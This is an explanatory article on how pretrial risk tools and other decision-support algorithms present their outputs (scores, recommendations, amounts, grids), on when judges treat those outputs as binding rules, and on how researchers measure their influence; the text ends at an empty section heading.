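# Output formats of decision-support algorithms, and when they work as rules

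## Kinds of output, and what it means for one to work as a rule

A decision-support algorithm is a procedure that turns facts about a case into a result for a person who then decides what to do. It can be a machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs or a checklist that a clerk adds up by hand. Judges consult such algorithms before setting bail, therapists before sending a patient to hospital, and loan officers before lending. In all these settings, the algorithm affects what happens only through what the person does with its result.

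An algorithm's *output format* is the form in which its result reaches the person, which can be a score, a proposed action, a sum of money, a set of arguments or a list of questions. *Adherence* is the share of decisions that match a recommendation, and an *override* is a decision that departs from it. *Influence* is the difference between the decisions people make with the output and those they would have made without it. People can follow an output that had no influence, because they would have decided the same way anyway, and an output can influence decisions without improving them.

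### One defendant, six outputs

In August 2018 police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge could let him wait for trial at home or hold him unless he posted money bail. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent the next 83 days in jail before his trial (McKay, *Who decides?*, 2025). Bail is legally meant to bring the defendant back to court and to protect the public, and a judge is supposed to pick the lightest condition that will do both. At the first hearing the judge may have the prosecutor's view, a recommendation from court staff and, if the court uses a risk tool, its results (Policy Research Associates, 2023).

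Suppose a defendant in White's position comes before a court that uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a common American risk tool. Staff enter nine facts about his age, charge and record. The PSA produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and sometimes a flag for violence. He gets a 4 on both scales.

A *prediction-only output* gives the judge the likelihood and no advice. The Superior Court of Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* lists probabilities beside a score of 4, which are 73 per cent for appearing in court and 68 per cent for staying free of arrest. A risk level is a coarser prediction. Between 2011 and 2013, Kentucky staff used an older checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions, added up the points, and called 0 to 5 "low", 6 to 13 "moderate" and 14 to 24 "high". Albright (2025),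 in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, explains that staff told the judge the level over the phone but not the points. The judge therefore heard "moderate" for a defendant with 6 points and for one with 13, but "high" for one with 14, just over the *cut-off*.

A *recommendation* names an action. The Calaveras grid assigns our defendant to release Level 1, its lowest. A *recommended amount* is a recommendation given as a number. The Utah Judicial Council's *Standing Committee on Pretrial Release and Supervision Meeting Agenda* (2021) includes a table of bail sums. The table lists $100 for a defendant with a score of 4 for missing court and an income below the poverty line, and $1,000 for one with the same score and at least twice that income. The judge uses the table only after deciding that money bail is necessary.

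The last two forms are hard to find in bail courts, so the examples here are imagined. An *evidence-only output* would list a verified address and a year in the area on one side, and a pending case and a missed hearing on the other, with no total or advice. A *question output* would consist of questions for the judge, such as "Why did he miss the earlier hearing?" and "Would a text message the day before be enough?" The judge would see a score only after answering, or would see no score at all.

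These forms overlap. The City of New Orleans attaches a release recommendation to every risk level, so telling a judge there that a person is "Risk Level III" in effect recommends "release with standard supervision". Colours can also convey advice. Trainers whose slides are among the Utah papers tell courts to keep orange and red out of their grids, because those colours imply that a person is dangerous when most people on pretrial release do fine.

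Other fields use different terms for the distinction between likelihood and advice. Medical researchers call a model *assistive* if it gives the doctor a probability and *directive* if it also recommends an action. In aviation, a *status display* shows the aircraft's condition, such as ice forming, and a *command display* shows the action to take. Experimenters who study AI advice often use *descriptive* and *prescriptive*. "Prediction-only output" covers assistive, descriptive and status displays (a status display may concern the present rather than the future, but it doesn't specify an action either). "Recommendation" covers directive, prescriptive and command displays. Lawyers also classify guidelines as mandatory, presumptive or advisory, but those terms describe how far an official is supposed to be bound, not the form of the output.

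### One prediction, many recommendations

A prediction is a claim about what is likely to happen, and we can check it against events, for example by counting whether about 73 in 100 defendants with that score come to court. A recommendation is a claim about what to do given that likelihood, and court appearances alone can't show whether it is right. Albright calls it the result of "a normative mapping from predictions to actions", where "normative" means that somebody has judged what ought to happen.

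That judgement is mostly about costs. In Albright's model of a bail judge, money bail is the better choice when

*probability of misconduct if released × cost of misconduct > probability of detention if bail is set × cost of detention.*

"Misconduct" here means a new arrest or a missed hearing. The algorithm helps to estimate its probability but supplies neither of the costs. In her model, the costs are damage to the judge's reputation, but a legislature might count crimes and lost jobs instead. Two people who accept the same 73 per cent probability can therefore get opposite results from the inequality if they assign different costs.

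A risk tool ranks people, but as Albright points out, the ranking contains no information about how many of them to jail. In June 2011, Kentucky's legislature began to recommend release without money bail for everyone scoring below 14 points, which was 90 per cent of cases. Judges had been granting such release in 32 per cent of cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched the judges' existing release rate, and that a cut-off of 2 would have implied fewer releases than before. The checklist, points and accuracy would have been the same with all three cut-offs. When supply is fixed, as with public housing for homeless people, a ranking nearly determines who gets a place, because officials go down the list until the places run out. Judges have no such limit on how often they set bail.

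Utah had a similar argument. Its table recommends no money bail for the three lowest scores. Some members of a legislative working group accepted the estimated chances of appearing but objected to recommending no money bail for people whose chance was only 80 to 90 per cent. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, written for courts that adopt the PSA, says that the scores are not instructions to a judge, and that a local team of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and others has to decide which release conditions go with which scores.

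Albright arranges the possibilities from least to most reliant on algorithms, in four settings:

1. People decide with no information from an algorithm.
2. People decide after seeing an algorithm's predictions.
3. People decide after seeing predictions and recommendations.
4. Rules based on the algorithm dictate the outcome.

Research on whether an algorithm could outperform judges compares the two ends of this list. Research on what happens when courts adopt a tool compares unaided judges with judges who have the tool. Albright objects that this second kind of research tends to lump predictions and recommendations together as "the algorithm". She separates them and finds that Kentucky's recommendation made lenient bail 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. In this scheme, recommended amounts count as recommendations. Evidence-only and question outputs have no obvious place in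 it, since a court could rely on them heavily without seeing a prediction.

The list also classifies what an institution gives its officials, not how they use it. A court can give its judges predictions and recommendations, leave every decision to them, and still see outcomes that look as if the judges had to follow the algorithm.

### Rules and rules of thumb

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave the standard account of what separates a rule from advice. He treats rules as generalisations, which give the wrong result in some cases. For example, a minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. The rule is *over-inclusive* because it also bars fifteen-year-olds who would drive responsibly, and *under-inclusive* because it doesn't bar irresponsible forty-year-olds.

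Whether a generalisation works as a rule depends on how the person applying it behaves when it misfires. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, a condensed version of his argument, Schauer (1991) describes two attitudes. A decision-maker may treat the generalisation as a rule of thumb and drop it when following it would not serve its purpose. Or she may treat it as *entrenched*, so that it gives her a reason to act even where departing from it would serve its purpose better. Only in the second case is she following a rule. DeCew (1994), in *Playing By the Rules*, a review of Schauer's book, retells a familiar example. A park bans vehicles to keep the peace, and someone proposes a war memorial that includes a real vehicle. The memorial would disturb nobody, but for Schauer the ban is still a reason to keep it out.

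An output *works as a rule* when it settles the decision even where the facts of the case, judged on their own, would support a different one. Suppose an output recommends close supervision because the defendant missed two hearings, and the judge learns that he was in hospital both times. This fact can outweigh the output if she treats it as advice, but if she orders supervision while believing that he doesn't need it, the output has worked as a rule.

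For Schauer, a rule exists relative to a person who treats it as one, so the same output can be a rule for one judge and a suggestion for her colleague. Rules also constrain people to different degrees. In a manuscript quoted in Moore's *Three Concepts of Rules* (1991), Schauer says that a rule constrains an agent to the extent that it requires actions different from those the agent would have taken without it. High adherence is therefore poor evidence that an output works as a rule. A judge who would have released every low-risk defendant anyway follows the recommendation every time without being constrained by it. Evidence that the output changed her decision is better but not sufficient, because it may have persuaded her, as advice is meant to do. The strongest evidence comes from cases in which she follows the output despite thinking it is wrong for the defendant.

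Most real rules are neither absolute nor mere suggestions. Schauer thinks American judges give legal rules *presumptive* force, meaning that they reach the result the rule indicates unless they have a very strong reason not to. They check for such a reason only briefly, and follow the rule unless one is obvious. A critic objected that this is no different from weighing everything and counting the value of having a rule as one more consideration. Schauer replied that the difference lies in who sets the rule's weight. Under a presumption, the rule comes with a certain force, which strong reasons can outweigh but which the judge cannot reduce to nothing just because she finds the rule pointless in a particular case. An override procedure can preserve that force or let the judge set the weight herself, and it does the latter if it accepts any stated reason.

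### What the label leaves open

Nearly every pretrial tool comes with a statement that it is advisory. The Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024) describes the PSA as an additional tool and leaves decisions to judges' discretion. The Utah Courts' *Code of Judicial Administration* (2020) lets judges deviate from the recommended sums if they assess the individual's risk and ability to pay. These statements establish who has the authority to decide, but not whether anybody will use that authority.

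One reason a judge might follow a recommendation she is free to reject is fear of blame. If she releases someone against the recommendation and he commits a violent crime, she has to answer for both the release and the departure. Albright reports that a Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed people, partly because the bail was inconsistent with his risk assessment. Albright also quotes a school therapist who wondered how anyone could let a person go with "this thing telling you someone is high risk". The therapist was describing only a prediction, but even that was hard to act against. These anecdotes cannot show how common such pressure is, but they show how an output with no legal force could come to settle cases. The designers of an advisory output may even want some of that effect. APPR calls its matrix a guide, but also tells courts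 to limit the grounds for deviation, since otherwise "exceptions may overshadow the rule".

Conversely, mandatory wording doesn't guarantee that an output will work as a rule. Kentucky's 2011 law made the risk level a compulsory part of the phone call between court staff and judge. The judge had to hear it but could set aside the recommendation by saying a couple of words, such as "flight risk". Ethnographers whom Albright cites have found that officials use algorithms differently from how they are expected to. Courts sometimes set aside binding legal rules too. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), one of Schauer's cases, a New York court refused to let a killer inherit from his victim, although the law of wills gave him the estate. In *United States v. Locke*, by contrast, the Supreme Court enforced a filing deadline of "before December 31" against people who had filed on December 31, although Congress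 had plainly misdrafted it.

### For rules and for discretion

Schauer defends having an official follow a rule even when she believes it gives the wrong result in the case in front of her, because her belief may be mistaken. Anyone with the power to depart from a rule when it gives a bad result will also depart from it when it only seems to. Rules and discretion both lead to errors, but those from discretion may well be worse where decision-makers are biased, ignorant or confused. Bail may be one such setting, since the decisions take a few minutes. Supporters of risk tools also argue for consistency, so that two defendants with the same record do not fare differently because they drew different judges. DeCew reports that Schauer puts less weight on this, because treating people alike can mean suppressing a difference that matters.

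The argument for discretion is that the judge has facts that the algorithm lacks. APPR gives the example of a person with no criminal history who is arrested for a first-degree violent offence. He scores very low, and the grid alone would release him with few or no conditions. The New Orleans court warns its judges that the PSA does not predict lethality in domestic violence cases. The algorithm's errors can also harm defendants. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group that turned against these tools in 2020, argues that they cannot distinguish someone who flees from someone who missed court because they had no childcare that morning. Its paper, reproduced in the Utah Judicial Council's agenda, adds that more than nine in ten people with the PSA's violence flag are not arrested for a violent offence while on release. A rule of detaining everyone with the flag would therefore be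 heavily over-inclusive.

Much of this disagreement is empirical, and the answer can differ from one court to the next. It depends on how often officials know a relevant fact that the algorithm lacks, and whether they override the algorithm in those cases or in others. Schauer expects no general answer, and acknowledges that people may exaggerate the risk of officials making mistakes.

Schauer regards rules as devices for allocating power, so the case for following one does not rest only on avoiding errors. His example is the US Congress, which may not rewrite the Constitution's age limits for senators even if its version would be better. Kentucky's elected legislators likewise chose the cut-off of 14, which was a decision about how many people to release without money bail. If a judge thinks a cut-off of 4 would be wiser, whether the judge should be free to act on that view depends partly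 on who had the authority to choose the cut-off.

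## How a prediction becomes a recommended action or amount

Kentucky applied its cut-off of 14 near the end of a series of steps. Court staff answered questions about the defendant, turned the answers into points, added them up and converted the total into a risk level. State law then specified an action for that level. Somebody had to choose how each step would work, and each step discarded some of what staff knew about the defendant.

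### From answers to a risk level

Kentucky used the checklist below from March 2011 until mid-2013, and both McKay and Albright reproduce it. The last column scores Ray, an invented defendant arrested for shoplifting while awaiting trial in another case. Ray has a full-time job and has lived at the same address for years. He once missed a court date in a misdemeanour case, and he has three recent misdemeanour convictions for drug possession.

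| Question | Points for "yes" | Points for "no" | Ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified local address, and in the area for the past year? | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Verified means of support? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Current charge a Class A, B or C felony? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New charge while another case is pending? | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Open warrant for missing court, or an earlier missed date in a felony or misdemeanour case? | 2 | 0 | 2 |
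| Missed court in a criminal traffic case? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier misdemeanour convictions? | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Earlier felony convictions? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier convictions for violent crime? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse? | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape? | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **13** |

Ray's drug convictions count twice, once as misdemeanours and once as a history of drug abuse. His total of 13 is the highest score still rated moderate. From June 2011, his judge would have heard this rating along with a recommendation to release him without money bail.

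Suppose that Ray lost his job a week before the arrest and has nobody to support him. The second answer changes to "no", which adds one point and raises his score to 14. The judge now hears that his risk is "high". The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so it didn't recommend money bail for them either. If Ray had kept his job and had no pending case, he would have scored 6 and still been "moderate".

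The points also depend on what staff can confirm in the hours after an arrest. They could answer "yes" to the address question only if they reached at least five people through the defendant's phone who could vouch for the address. If Ray's friends had not answered the phone, he would have scored 15 even with a job.

The weights were also a choice, and Kentucky revised them. Austin, Ocker and Bhati, in *Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument Validation* (2010), found a strong association between the risk levels of an earlier version and defendants' missed hearings and new arrests. They also report that the state's pretrial agency had modelled the tool on instruments from elsewhere, whereas Albright writes that the agency fitted it to Kentucky's own data. In March 2011, the points for a pending case rose from 5 to 7, those for a missed court date in a felony or misdemeanour case fell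 from 4 to 2, and the minimum score for the high level rose from 13 to 14. The new weight for a pending case alone moved a person with no other points from the low level to moderate.

The cut-off of 14, which Albright attributes to "the state", came from two decisions. Legislators made one in the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), which provides that a court "shall" release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money up front. For moderate-risk defendants, the court must also consider extras such as GPS monitoring or drug tests. This section contains no score and doesn't mention the checklist. Whoever set the checklist's risk categories had already made the other decision, that 13 was moderate. The statute also makes the duty to release depend on how much risk the defendant poses, which may help explain why a judge could override the recommendation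 by saying "flight risk".

### Deriving a cut-off from the costs of error

If the output is a probability, a cut-off follows from the costs of the two possible errors. Imagine a court that has to decide whether to supervise people who might miss a hearing. It can supervise somebody who would have come anyway, which is a needless action, or it can leave somebody alone who then fails to come, which is a missed case. Let *p* be the probability that the person will miss the hearing without supervision. Supervising has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(needless action), and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × C(missed case). Supervising is therefore cheaper when

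*p > C(needless action) / [C(needless action) + C(missed case)].*

If a missed case is four times as bad as a needless action, the cut-off for acting is a risk of 1/5, or 20 per cent. If the two are equally bad, it is 50 per cent. A court using the first cut-off would recommend supervision for a defendant with a 30 per cent risk of missing a hearing, but a court using the second would not. Among 100 such defendants, supervising everyone would mean 70 needless actions, and supervising no one would mean 30 missed hearings. If each missed hearing is as bad as four needless actions, 30 missed hearings are as bad as 120 needless actions, so it is better to supervise everyone. If the two are equally bad, 70 needless actions are worse than 30 missed hearings, so it is better to supervise no one.

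The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the ratio of harms that a cut-off implies. A court that supervises everyone whose predicted risk is above 10 per cent is treating a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless action. An agency that sets its cut-off so that a third of defendants fall above it also adopts some ratio, even if nobody there discussed one.

Two of the formula's assumptions are often false. The first is that acting costs nothing when the action was needed, but supervising any defendant takes up an officer's time. If supervision always costs 1 and a missed hearing still costs 4, the cut-off rises from 20 to 25 per cent. (Albright's inequality for bail judges likewise counts the cost of every detention, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.) The second assumption is that the action always works. If supervision prevents only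 half of the missed hearings, the cut-off doubles to 50 per cent, and supervision is no longer recommended for the defendant with a 30 per cent risk.

A risk score doesn't measure how well an action works, so designers have to find that out separately. APPR's guide reports that court-date reminders improve appearance rates by about 30 to 50 per cent, while research on supervision has had mixed results. Two studies found that supervising people who were unlikely to fail either had no effect or made outcomes worse. In Kentucky, Austin, Ocker and Bhati found that low-risk defendants with special conditions, such as drug testing, failed more often than the average low-risk defendant. They could not show that the conditions were the cause, and judges may have imposed conditions on defendants who worried them for other reasons. But if supervision does make low-risk people more likely to fail, no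 ratio of costs justifies recommending it for them.

### Deriving an amount

The best amount to recommend also depends on the consequences of being wrong. For example, a hospital's software might have to recommend a number of days of home nursing after an operation, when five similar past patients needed 10, 12, 14, 24 and 40 days.

If an error of ten days is ten times as bad as an error of one day, the best single number is the median, 14. It is off by a total of 42 days across the five past amounts, compared with 48 days for a recommendation of 20. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, so that ten days is a hundred times as bad as one, the best number is the mean, 20. Squaring gives the 40-day patient much more weight. A recommendation of 14 is off by 26 days for that patient, and the resulting penalty of 676 is larger than the total penalty of 616 for all five patients with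 a recommendation of 20.

Under both of these penalties, too much and too little are equally bad. Suppose instead that each missing day is three times as bad as each unneeded day, because patients who go without care end up back in hospital. We can then find the best amount by deciding, one day at a time, whether to add another. This is the cut-off problem again, with an unneeded day as the needless action and a missing day as the missed case. Another day is worth adding if the probability that the patient needs it is above 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent. Two of the five past patients (40 per cent) needed more than 14 days, so we keep adding days. Only one (20 per cent) needed more than 24, so we stop there and recommend 24 days.

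Statisticians call such a number a *quantile*. In this case it is the 75th percentile, the smallest amount that would have been enough for at least three-quarters of the past patients. The general rule is

*share of cases to cover = C(too little) / [C(too little) + C(too much)].*

If both errors are equally bad, the share is one half, which gives the median. The same five records can therefore produce a recommendation of 14, 20 or 24 days, and a nurse who sees only "24 days" can't tell whether patients like this one typically need 24 or whether the designers chose a high number to be safe. A range of 12 to 24 days (the 25th to 75th percentile) would show her how much patients vary, but not which error the designers considered worse.

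In this example, the records show how many days patients needed, but in many fields they show only how much somebody decided to give. The median of past prison sentences predicts what a judge would usually impose. It becomes a recommendation only if somebody adds that future judges should do the same, as the drafters of some sentencing guidelines have done. To recommend a bail amount because it will bring people back to court, a designer also needs to know how attendance changes as the amount rises. According to APPR's guide, no study has shown that larger amounts improve attendance, so a table in which bail rises with risk can't be based on evidence that they do.

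### Decision grids

Courts that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) usually present their trade-offs in a *decision grid*, a table with a preferred outcome in each cell, rather than as formulas. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance gives an example from Mesa County, Colorado, with the defendant's risk along one side and the seriousness of the charge along the other. The PSA's grid, called a release conditions matrix, has the score for missing court on one side and the score for a new arrest on the other.

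Those scores have already lost some detail. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works*, four of the PSA's factors feed the score for missing court, seven feed the score for a new arrest, and five feed the violence flag. Staff add up the points for each outcome and convert the totals into the two scores and the flag. The points came from a statistical model that estimated each factor's odds ratio, the number by which the factor multiplies the odds of failure. Stanford Law School (2019) quotes Dr Lowenkamp's explanation that the developers rounded these ratios to make scoring easier and the tool more widely usable. Two factors with odds ratios of 1.6 and 2.4, for instance, would both round to 2. The definition of an outcome also removes distinctions. A "new arrest" includes a citation or summons, so a person who received a summons for a minor offence counts as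 a failure just like one whom police took into custody for burglary.

The probability that a score stands for also varies by place and time. Nationally, 47 per cent of people with a 6, the worst score for new arrests, had no new arrest, according to *Smart Justice* (Center for Effective Public Policy, 2025). *Legal and Evidence-Based Pretrial Practices in Montana* (Jones, 2025) puts the figure at 65 per cent in five Montana counties between 2018 and 2021. For Montana cases that closed between 2023 and 2025, it is 46 per cent. The two Montana samples may cover different counties, so the drop need not mean that defendants changed. Still, a judge who learned in training what a 6 meant could badly misjudge the probability a few years later.

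The newer figure comes from the Montana Judicial Branch's *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026), which took effect in March 2026. Its cells contain three release levels. At Level 1, defendants get court reminders and must follow basic conditions, such as attending hearings and staying in the state. Level 2 adds a check-in with a case manager at least once a month, and Level 3 raises this to at least twice a month. At Level 3, a judge may also require money bail, unless the offence is minor.

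A defendant who scores 4 on both scales gets Level 2 in Montana, but the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts him on the fourth of five risk levels. The two places may differ in how often such defendants fail, how many case managers they can pay for, or how they weigh a missed hearing against months of check-ins. The grids alone don't show which of these explains the difference.

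A judge who looks only at the release level also can't tell whether a defendant is more likely to miss court or to be arrested again. In Montana, a defendant who scores 2 for missing court and 5 for a new arrest gets Level 2, and so does one who scores 5 and 3. The first defendant's scores go with a 90 per cent chance of appearing in court and a 57 per cent chance of staying free of arrest, and the second's go with 53 and 75 per cent. The second may mostly need help getting to court, while the first would probably come anyway.

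### Who fills in the cells

Montana's Pretrial Advisory Committee sets the release conditions. The matrix describes the committee's choices as an allocation of "pretrial resources", so the cells depend partly on how much supervision the state can provide. APPR's guide advises teams to picture a typical person with each pair of scores and write in what they would usually want for that person. When a court first adopts the PSA, the team has to do this without knowing how often local defendants with those scores come to court, though it may borrow figures from elsewhere. APPR expects the choices to become "less subjective" as local data accumulate. Those data can correct the success rates, but the committee still has to judge how many needless check-ins are worth one avoided missed hearing.

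Montana's committee also set minimum levels for some charges. A second drink-driving charge requires at least Level 2 and substance testing, and a charge of assaulting or strangling a partner requires at least Level 2, even if the defendant has the lowest score on both scales. A judge may depart from the matrix because of the circumstances of the case or the defendant, including a serious charge or a violence flag.

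The matrix names an action, so it gives a recommendation in the ordinary sense, but only about release conditions. A judge is supposed to consult it only after deciding to release the defendant. Jones's training slides say that it doesn't recommend release or detention. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) says that it provides only "presumptive" conditions from which a judge starts, not "recommendations." APPR (2022) tells courts never to put detention or financial conditions in a matrix, but Montana allows money bail at Level 3.

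In New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), staff follow numbered steps and check the charges before they reach the grid at Step 9. Certain gun charges produce a final result of "No Release Recommended" whatever the scores. Two earlier arrests that were both still pending at the time of the new offence produce the same result provisionally. After the grid, certain other serious charges make the recommendation stricter.

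Several institutions have shaped that list. In April 2017, the New Jersey Attorney General's Office (2017) asked the courts to modify both the PSA and the framework, after gathering comments from prosecutors and police. The courts had already changed the wording for the highest-risk defendants a month earlier. Until then, staff had given judges a recommendation that mentioned both detention and release on strict conditions. The courts' acting administrative director replaced it with "No Release Recommended", explaining that the two options were never meant to carry equal weight (New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division, 2017). Judges could have read the old wording as leaving the choice open, so the change made the recommendation more definite even though the defendant's risk was the same.

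In 2022, a new state law required pretrial staff to recommend against release for specified gun offences, and the New Jersey Supreme Court updated the framework to match (New Jersey Courts, 2022). Defendants with one of those charges now get the same recommendation whatever their predicted risk scores.

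## Measuring whether decisions follow the output

New Jersey's framework determines what staff recommend for a defendant with one of the listed gun charges, but a judge still decides whether to release him. The adherence rate, which is how often judges follow the recommendation, doesn't reliably measure the recommendation's influence, because it can be high when the output has little influence and low when it has a lot.

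Suppose two pretrial offices use the same tool. Office A's decisions match the recommendation in 90 of 100 cases, and office B's match it in 70. Without the tool, A would have made the matching decision in 85 cases, and B in only 40. The tool therefore raised agreement by 5 cases in A and 30 in B, so it influenced B more even though B's adherence was lower.

Even these differences are net figures. In office A, the tool may have moved 5 decisions towards its recommendations and none away from them. Or, if some staff react against it, it may have moved 12 towards and 7 away, changing 19 decisions in total. The figure of 85 is also not in A's files, because they contain only decisions that staff made with the tool.

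### Followers, defiers and people who would have done it anyway

If the same judge decided the same defendant's case twice, once with a recommendation to release him and once with a recommendation to detain him, the two decisions could follow four possible patterns.

| Response | If the tool recommends release | If the tool recommends detention |
|---|---|---|
| Follows it either way | Release | Detain |
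| Always releases | Release | Release |
| Always detains | Detain | Detain |
| Does the opposite | Detain | Release |

Economists classify decision-makers by how they respond to a recommendation. Compliers follow it, defiers do the opposite, and always-takers and never-takers make the same decision whatever the recommendation is. The output governs only the complier's decision. A judge who would release a defendant regardless of the output still adheres perfectly whenever the tool recommends release, so adherence alone doesn't show that the tool influenced her. The labels apply to a judge's response in a particular case, so one judge can be a complier with one defendant and an always-taker with the next.

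McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, add a third situation, in which the tool makes no recommendation. Some compliers would have released the defendant without one. For them, a recommendation to release changes nothing, and only a recommendation to detain would have made a difference. The third situation also shows that the output can change the decision of a judge whom the table lists as always detaining. She might release a defendant if she has no report on him, but detain him after reading any report, whatever it recommends, because reading it makes her more cautious.

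McLaughlin and Spiess think this response and defiance are both unusual, and mostly make sense only when the tool is badly designed or the incentives are perverse. They also point out that a person's response depends on the whole pattern of recommendations. For example, a recommendation to hire someone carries little information if the algorithm recommends hiring everybody. The explanation, the interface and the person's experience with the tool can also affect the response, so a judge who complies with one output format might ignore another.

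We can never see both columns of the table for a single case, because the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) makes only one recommendation in each. PBS Wisconsin reported on a hearing in Dane County for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases. The prosecution asked for a $300 cash bond, and the defence asked for release on a signature. The court official called it "a close call", ordered a signature bond and said this was to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". This sounds like a complier, but the official might have ordered a signature bond even if the PSA had recommended cash.

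Researchers can estimate how common each response is across a group of similar cases. Suppose a court assigned recommendations at random, and judges released 80 per cent of defendants with a recommendation to release and 50 per cent of those with a recommendation to detain. If there are no defiers (cases in which the judge would do the opposite of the recommendation), judges would always release 50 per cent, always detain 20 per cent, and follow the tool for the other 30 per cent. But the same rates would also result if judges always released 45 per cent, always detained 15 per cent, followed the tool for 35 per cent and did the opposite for 5 per cent. Researchers usually assume that there are no defiers, an assumption called *monotonicity*, but these two rates can't show whether it is true.

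### Showing the output in half the cases

A court can randomise whether the judge sees the real recommendation, though it is unlikely to recommend jail at random. Dane County ran such a trial from mid-2017 until the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges. A clerk numbered the cases as they came in, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. Staff gave the judge a printout only for even-numbered cases. It showed the scores, a recommendation, and the facts about age and criminal record behind them. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a promise to return that requires no upfront payment.

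Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 first hearings from the first year. Judges ordered signature bonds in 705 of 943 cases without the PSA and 705 of 948 cases with it, about 75 per cent of each group. From these totals, the PSA seems to have had no influence.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared each decision with the PSA's recommendation, including recommendations that staff had calculated but not shown to judges. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases without the printout and 75.5 per cent with it. The increase of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Based on the paper's counts, signature bonds rose from 85 to 89 per cent of the cases in which the PSA recommended one, and cash bail rose from 43 to 52 per cent of the cases in which it recommended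 cash. Because these changes went in opposite directions, the overall number of signature bonds barely changed.

Dane County therefore looks more like office A than office B. Judges would have made nearly all of the matching decisions without the PSA, so the 75.5 per cent figure alone could make its influence seem larger than it was. But the influence was larger for some defendants. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that people with a score of 5 for new arrests, the second-highest, received signature bonds in 45 per cent of cases with the PSA and 58 per cent without it. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

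Because nobody could predict or manipulate the case numbers, the two groups were comparable. The design also depends on the printout in one case having no effect on decisions in others. If judges learned from the printouts which kinds of defendant the PSA rates as low-risk, and applied this in the odd-numbered cases, the trial would understate the PSA's influence. The researchers analysed only each person's first arrest in the period to reduce this problem, and found no sign of it. To compare defendants' later behaviour, they also had to assume that the PSA affected defendants only through the judge's decision. The trial tested everything on the printout together, so it can't show whether judges reacted to the scores, the recommendation or the criminal record.

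Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA did not significantly change how often judges made the wrong choice between cash bail and a signature bond. Nobody can observe how a person on cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, so the judges' full error rate is unknown, with or without the PSA. The difference between the two error rates can still be calculated, because randomisation gives both groups about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If, for example, judges with the PSA gave signature bonds to three fewer such people per hundred cases, they must have imposed unnecessary cash bail on three more.

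They also estimated that the PSA alone would have tended to do worse than the judges, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. Imai and colleagues had likewise concluded that the PSA's recommendations may be too severe, unless a missed hearing or new crime does enough harm. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) used the trial's data to look for better scoring and recommendation rules.

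With the complete data, Danser and colleagues found no significant change in missed hearings, new arrests, days in jail or racial fairness. For example, 28 per cent of people were arrested again in cases with the PSA, and 27 per cent in cases without it. They suggest two possible explanations. The scores may have been poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, and bail itself may have made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would have behaved well under one bail decision and badly under another. If that is right, even a much more influential tool could have improved outcomes very little there.

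### Looking for a jump at the cut-off

Many courts show judges the output in every case, so researchers have no cases without it to use as a comparison. They can instead compare defendants just below a cut-off with those just above it. The two groups have nearly the same predicted risk but different recommendations, so if the release rate drops suddenly at the cut-off, the output probably caused the drop.

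This works only if nothing else that matters to the judge changes at the cut-off score and staff cannot push people across it. In Kentucky, for example, an employee who wanted a borderline defendant in the high-risk group could have stopped phoning the defendant's friends before enough of them had vouched for his address.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's tool gives each defendant between 0 and 30 points for the risk of a new arrest, and groups the points into scores from 1 to 6. It recommends detention for anyone with a 6. At the cut-off where the recommendation changes from release to detention, the share of defendants released falls by nearly 14 percentage points.

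The judge's report also shows the score, which goes from 5 to 6 at the same cut-off, so the fall combines the effects of a worse score and a harsher recommendation. It also applies only to borderline defendants. The tool may have less influence on decisions about people with very low scores, whom most judges would release anyway.

Judges in this city overrode 12 per cent of the tool's recommendations to release, 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain, and 18 per cent of its recommendations overall. Although they overrode most recommendations to detain, the drop at the cut-off shows that the change in output affected a substantial share of borderline cases.

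These override rates also depend on what counts as following the tool. Angelova and colleagues count a defendant as released if he got out at any point before trial, including by paying money bail. The tool never recommends money bail, but judges set it in about 47 per cent of cases. If setting money bail always counted as an override, the overall override rate would be at least 47 per cent instead of 18.

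### Changing the output while the prediction stays fixed

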